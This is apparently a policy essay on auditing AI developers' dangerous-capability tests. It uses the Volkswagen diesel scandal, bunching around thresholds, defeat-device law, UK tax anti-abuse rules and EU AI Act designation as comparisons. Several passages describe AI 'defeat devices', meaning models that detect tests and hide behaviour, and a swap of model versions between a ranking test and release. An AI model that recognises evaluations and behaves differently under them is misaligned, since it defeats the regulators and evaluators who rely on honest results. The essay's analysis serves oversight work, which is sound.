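On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. The companies also committed to setting minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline.

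It is also unclear whether the auditors will examine the tests for dangerous abilities. The White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), describes controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that a company has such controls without checking whether its biology test would catch a dangerous model. To check the test, the auditor would need permission to run it on known positives and to read the logs of discarded runs.

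Who pays the auditor matters too. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. The payment rule removes the most obvious incentive to reach a convenient conclusion. But if the company also chooses the evaluator, a firm that keeps finding problems may not be hired again, so it would be safer for the government to choose.

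In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a bipartisan bill that would go further, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would also introduce civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Transformer reported in December that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

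Evaluators who worked inside a company could watch it choose its tests instead of reconstructing the plan from logs months later. They would also see alarming runs that the company left out of its final report. But they might grow close to the people they were supposed to check, and they would still need the right to run tests that the company hadn't chosen.

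## Judging by results after release and by fixed legal standards

An evaluator inside the company can check a model before release, and afterward outsiders can compare what the developer declared about the model with what it does. Suppose a developer screens a model for hacking ability with a multiple-choice quiz, without letting it run code, and plans live exercises only if the model scores at least 50. It scores 45. The developer declares that the model can't break into a company's network unaided, and releases it. Three months later, university researchers give the model ordinary software tools, and it breaks into 12 of 20 practice networks. The researchers can tell from this result that the declaration was wrong, without reading the developer's messages.

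The comparison works only if the developer declared something specific. If it had written that its tests "did not indicate elevated risk", the 12 break-ins wouldn't contradict that statement.

### The Volkswagen diesels

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable equipment and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, along highways and up and down a mountain. They measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The report did not name the cars, but a later presentation by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), named them and listed the project's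 award as about $69,000.

| Car | NOx on the road, relative to the US limit | NOx in the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | 22 mg/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | 16 mg/km, just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on the mountain route (about 10 times) | Not tested |

Some gap between road and laboratory emissions is normal. Daniel Carder, one of the engineers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three to four times over a whole trip would not have surprised the team. The Volkswagens had not broken a road limit, because the United States had none for cars at the time, but the size of their gap stood out. The engineers had started each drive with a warm engine, which should have lowered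 the emissions. The BMW showed that a diesel could stay within the limit on most of the same roads, but it was a very small control group, since it was only one car and of another make.

A less thorough road test might have missed the problem. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody of cheating. They suggested that the periodic cleaning of the Jetta's soot filter explained part of its excess emissions, and they warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested.

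California's regulator, working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to a statement of facts that Volkswagen later agreed with the US Department of Justice, its staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered software fixes that did not address the real cause. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which would have kept them off the market. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently during a test. The software fully cleaned the exhaust only when it detected the driving pattern used in the official test.

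Proof of intent came later. The statement of facts describes a May 2006 email in which an engineer warned colleagues that one function was "pure" cycle-beating. It also describes a meeting that November at which a supervisor approved the software and told staff, in effect, not to get caught. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents before the investigation, though Volkswagen recovered many of them. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty* reports that an engineer named Liang admitted that his group had designed the software after realising it could not build an engine that met the US limit. In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*.

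The regulators therefore had their strongest leverage about a year and a half before the guilty plea, when their only evidence was a gap that Volkswagen could not explain. If they had needed the 2006 emails to refuse a certificate, the 2016 models would probably have gone on sale.

The scandal also changed routine testing. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced within a week of formally accusing Volkswagen that it would screen for such software in its ordinary checks. The European Union was already working on a road test, which new types of car had to pass from September 2017. At first the test allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, so a diesel with a limit of 80 mg/km could emit 168 mg/km on the road. The EU later tightened this allowance. A car that exceeds it fails, and the regulator doesn't have to find out whether the cause is a trick,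 a design fault or a cold climate.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

An AI regulator could copy the West Virginia method by testing released models under conditions closer to real use. It would first need to know how large a gap between its results and the developer's is normal, and nobody has a figure for AI equivalent to Carder's three to four times. A regulator could estimate one by retesting many developers' models in the same way. If the retest scores were usually 1.2 to 1.6 times the developers' own, a developer whose model scored five times its declared result should have to explain the difference.

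"Defeat device" is the legal term for equipment like Volkswagen's software. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) defines an AI version by three elements: something that detects a test, a hidden change in behaviour when a test is detected, and a resulting gap between performance in the test and in use. The definition covers a model that learned on its own to recognise tests as well as one that a developer rigged. It excludes a filter that openly refuses dangerous requests, because the change in behaviour is not hidden.

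One of its main examples is a swap of model versions by Meta. In April 2025, the company submitted a chat model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but released a different version to the public. The submitted version briefly ranked second. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected. It then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. People can debate how hidden the swap was, since the model's name included the word "Experimental", and a high ranking advertises a model rather than keeping it below a safety threshold. But the same swap would work in a safety test, and outsiders can catch it only if they can check that the tested and released versions match.

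Unlike Volkswagen, the developer with the quiz has a model that is the same in the test and in use, and the quiz is too easy on it. Europe's old laboratory test is a closer comparison, because it involved only gentle driving, and even cars without cheating software polluted more on the road than in the test. A regulator who thinks only of Volkswagen could end up searching the model for a hidden switch when the fault lies in the test.

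Exhaust is also much easier to observe than a dangerous ability. A car emits NOx on every trip, but few of a model's users will ask it for help with a weapon, and those who do will hide it. If 30 attackers got serious help and each had a 5% chance of being noticed, the chance that all 30 would go unnoticed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A few months without a noticed case after release is therefore weak evidence that the developer's declaration was right, and outsiders need to test for the ability directly.

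A model can become more dangerous when users find better prompts and tools, whereas no new driving technique made the Jetta pollute more. So, as with any retest, a break-in counts against the quiz only if it used tools available on the release date.

The US regulators could also keep a car off the market by refusing to certify it, whereas a developer generally needs no certificate to release a model. Without that power, an AI regulator that asks about an odd gap can get the same evasive answers Volkswagen gave and is less able to insist on better ones.

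### Patterns across many models

A regulator can also look for evasion in the results of a whole industry. If crossing a threshold brings a large cost, and some companies adjust their products to avoid crossing it, an unusual number of products will fall just short of it. Economists call this bunching.

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, for example, exempts a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more but charges the maker $1,000 for one rated at 22.4, and the tax rises in further steps as ratings fall. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers responded to the steps in this tax, and to those in the fuel economy labels on new cars, by adjusting ratings so that a car just qualified for better treatment. Training compute thresholds work in the opposite direction, since a model gets better treatment by staying below the line.

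To measure bunching, a researcher counts the products in each narrow interval, draws a smooth curve through the counts far from the line, and compares that curve with the counts near the line. Suppose the curve predicts 40 cars in the interval just above 22.5 and 40 in the one just below, but the actual counts are 65 and 15. Then about 25 cars have moved across the line. The shortage below the line matters because an excess above it might mean only that the interval contains a popular kind of car.

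This shows that carmakers responded to the tax but not that they did anything wrong. A carmaker that fits better tyres and raises a car from 22.3 to 22.5 has done what the tax encourages, even though the change cuts fuel use by less than 1% and saves the carmaker $1,000 a car. Another might have reached 22.5 by choosing an unusually efficient car for the test, and its car would be counted in the same way. It is also impossible to tell from the count which cars moved. Of the 65 just above the line, 40 would have been there anyway, so one picked at random has a 38% chance of having moved.

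The same is true of AI. If many models ended up just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, some developers might have trained smaller models because of it, while others might have used shortcuts, such as distillation, that preserve ability at a lower operation count. A regulator would have to examine the models to tell these cases apart.

No published study appears to have looked for bunching in AI training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates for many models, but leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. An estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is too imprecise to show whether a model falls just above or just below a threshold. The European Commission could get a more precise result from the developers' own counts, though its 30% tolerance for error would still limit that precision.

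There are also very few models to count. Suppose that without any evasion, half the models close to the threshold would fall below it, and that evasion moves half of the rest across, so that 75% end up below. A researcher who wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm would need the following results:

| Models close to the threshold | Number that must be below it | Chance of detecting the evasion |
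|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 24% |
| 20 | 15 | 62% |
| 40 | 26 | 95% |

Collecting 40 models could take nearly 14 years, and by then the threshold would probably have changed. This estimate assumes that developers release 30 large models a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, so that only about three a year fall between 0.8 and 1.25 times 10²⁵.

Test scores might be more useful, because each model produces many of them. If a developer published 60 scores with their cutoffs and a suspicious number fell one or two points short, outsiders could ask to see the discarded runs. But scores from one model are related, so 60 of them provide less information than 60 separate models would. A developer could also defeat the check by publishing fewer scores.

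### Defeat devices in US and European law

A fixed legal standard lets a regulator act on a single case. US rules define a defeat device as a part that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) lists exceptions, mainly for cases where the official test substantially includes those conditions, the part protects the vehicle against damage or accident, or the part does no more than starting the engine requires. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) uses nearly the same words. Both definitions cover parts that sense variables such as speed or temperature "for the purpose of" changing how the emission controls work. Neither mentions what the manufacturer wanted or knew, so courts have had to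 decide what "purpose" means.

In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a broad view of what counts as a defeat device. The case concerned a Volkswagen van whose exhaust cleaning, after a software update in 2017, worked fully only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The seller argued that every maker of diesels of that generation used such a "temperature window" and that the German authority had approved it. The Austrian court that referred the case pointed out that the temperature in Germany and Austria is usually below 15°C. The Court of Justice ruled that the software was a defeat device because it weakened the controls in ordinary European driving, and did not require proof that the software recognised a test.

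The English High Court disagreed in July 2026, in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants against several carmakers. The judge, Cockerill (2026), called the EU definition "less than helpfully" worded. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and "objectively" operate with the purpose of making the controls work better during it, according to the court's press summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). Higher emissions on the road were not enough without an intention to make the controls behave differently under test. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) explains that she declined to follow *GSMB Invest* because she thought it rested on a factual error by the Austrian court and on flawed legal reasoning.

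According to Brick Court Chambers (2026), whose barristers acted for Mercedes, the High Court applied the narrower reading and found one of ten alleged Mercedes devices and one of six alleged Peugeot-Citroën devices unlawful. It found none of those alleged against Ford, Renault or Nissan unlawful. On the broader reading, the court would have found at least one device in cars from each of the lead manufacturers, though most of the allegations would still have failed. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes Benz Cars UK Limited and others*, recorded that the claimants were preparing to seek permission to appeal in August.

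The ruling weakens the claim that defeat-device law ignores intent. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, published a month earlier, recommended the term partly because emissions law combined it with strict liability, meaning liability without fault. That fairly describes the broad reading, but not English law since July. English courts can still infer a device's purpose from how it operates, without a confession from the engineer who designed it.

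Under the English reading, the developer with the quiz would not have broken the law, because nothing in its model detects a test. The broad reading is more promising, because the van was clean only between 15 and 33°C, and the model is harmless only when it can't run code, although ordinary customers let it run code every day. But the law concerns the product's design, and the quiz is not part of the model, so an AI law would also have to cover test settings. It could prohibit developers from relying on a score obtained under conditions much narrower than normal use, unless an exception applied. The danger of a test escaping onto the internet might be an acceptable exception, much like protecting an engine, but saving $300,000 on equipment would not be.

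The US duty to disclose may be even more useful than the definition. Muncrief and colleagues explain that a carmaker applying for a US certificate must list every such part, describe what it senses, and explain why any that weakens the controls is not a defeat device. The EU rules then in force had no close equivalent. The ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* calls it "really difficult" to prove that a car has a defeat device, which makes it more important that the carmaker has to do the explaining. Under a similar rule, the AI developer would have to list and explain, before release, each difference between the tested and released versions of its model, including that the tested version took the quiz without its tools. If it left this out, the regulator could penalise the omission without arguing about how good the quiz was.

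### Double reasonableness in UK tax law

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, deals with tax schemes that follow the letter of the law. A scheme is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The judge decides whether anyone could reasonably think the scheme was reasonable, not whether it was. If respectable opinion is divided, the taxpayer wins. The tax authority has the burden of proof and must first consult an independent panel, whose opinion the court must consider.

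The court considers whether the results fit the policy behind the tax rules, whether the scheme involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it is meant to exploit a flaw in those rules. Motive plays some part, because the rule applies only if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the scheme's main purposes. But the court draws that conclusion from the circumstances, so a taxpayer can't avoid the rule by not stating their reasons.

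To apply this to the quiz, a regulator would ask a panel of independent testers whether any competent colleague could defend a quiz without tools as a screen for hacking ability. Several might have defended it in 2022, but the panel would struggle to find one who would by late 2026, since Project Naptime had shown two years earlier how far a model's success rate could rise with better software. The developer would probably lose, particularly if it had removed tools it used in its other tests, because removing them would look like an abnormal step.

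The test protects honest developers well because it leaves room for disagreement, but that is also its main weakness in AI. If seven of ten experts think a protocol is poor and three sincerely defend it, the developer's result still stands. In a young field, most protocols will have a few defenders, and some of the experts will have worked for the companies. The test would catch the worst protocols but miss many other bad ones.

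### EU designation below the compute threshold

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, provided the Commission finds that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

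Suppose training the model in the example took 8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the 12 break-ins showed it was as capable as the best models, the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk without judging the quiz. The developer would then take on the Act's duties for such models, and could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

Designation therefore starts the developer's duties, which is the most urgent need when a protocol has failed. It doesn't penalise anyone, so the Commission can fairly use it on an honest developer. However, it depends on how the model compares with the most advanced models, not on the developer's own threshold. A small model that specialised in biology could help a novice make a weapon and still fall well short of the leading models in general ability. The Commission would find it harder to justify designating that model, although the danger might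 be greater.

### Objections to judging by outcomes

Once people know that a model was dangerous, the warning signs look obvious, and a protocol that seemed sensible at the time looks reckless. But even a good protocol misses some dangerous models. Suppose 1,000 developers each test one dangerous model, 800 with a protocol that catches 95% of such models and 200 with the quiz, which catches 30%. The good protocol misses 40 models and the quiz misses 140. A miss is therefore a strong reason to examine a protocol, but in this example 22% of the misses come from developers who did nothing wrong.

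A regulator can reduce hindsight bias by hiding the outcome from the reviewers. It could give them the developer's protocol, mixed with several for models that caused no trouble, and ask which they would have accepted on the release date. If they accept the protocol that failed, the developer still has to add safeguards but has a good defence against a fine.

A more serious objection is that the harm may come before the evidence. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with the software in the United States, over model years 2009 to 2016, before the authorities stopped it. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, an accurate finding about the protocol afterwards won't undo the harm. But the West Virginia engineers measured exhaust without waiting for cases of lung disease, and outsiders can likewise measure a model's ability before anyone misuses it. They can do so early if the developer releases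 the model to a few vetted customers first. If the developer publishes the weights, even the first day of release is too late, so a regulator has to rely on checks before release, such as trying the protocol on models known to be dangerous.

Developers may also fear that any honest mistake will ruin them. The EU's road test had an allowance above the laboratory limit, partly because portable equipment is less precise. Regulators could include a similar allowance in AI rules and judge a developer on many predictions instead of one. Suppose a developer states for each of 20 models that there is a 5% chance that outsiders will show within six months that the model is over the threshold. If those estimates are accurate, outsiders should show this for about one model. They would show it for four or more less than 2% of the time, so that result would justify closer supervision whatever the reason.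 The method suits companies that release many models, but not thresholds where a single miss could be a disaster.

The hardest objection to answer is that punishing developers for what they find gives them a reason to stop looking. Suppose that after release, a developer can spend $100,000 searching for overlooked abilities, with a 10% chance of finding that the model is over the threshold. The penalty would be $50 million. If the developer doesn't search and the model is over the threshold, outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it.

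- If it searches and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $100,000 + 0.1 × $50 million = $5.1 million.
- If it doesn't search, it expects to pay 0.1 × 0.2 × $50 million = $1 million.

A developer that cared only about money would not search. Better outside testing wouldn't change this, because even if outsiders always found the problem, not searching would cost $5 million, slightly less than searching. But if the regulator cut the penalty to $5 million for developers that report the problem themselves, searching would cost $600,000 and become the cheaper choice.

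The EPA has such a policy for pollution. Since 2000 it has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, report it within 21 days and correct it, as long as they do so before anyone else would have found it. The agency can still recover the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and violations that cause serious harm don't qualify. Volkswagen would not have qualified either, since it admitted the truth only after more than a year of questions.

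Similar protection for AI developers would need limits, because a developer could otherwise release a model after a weak test, collect the early sales and report the problem a month later. The protection should therefore cover the fine but not the duty to add safeguards, and a developer that repeatedly reports the same kind of mistake should lose the protection. A regulator could also require certain searches for problems after release, so that a developer could not save money by not looking. The law would also have to stop companies from cutting off researchers who test released models in good faith, since a developer that fears their findings has a reason to block them.
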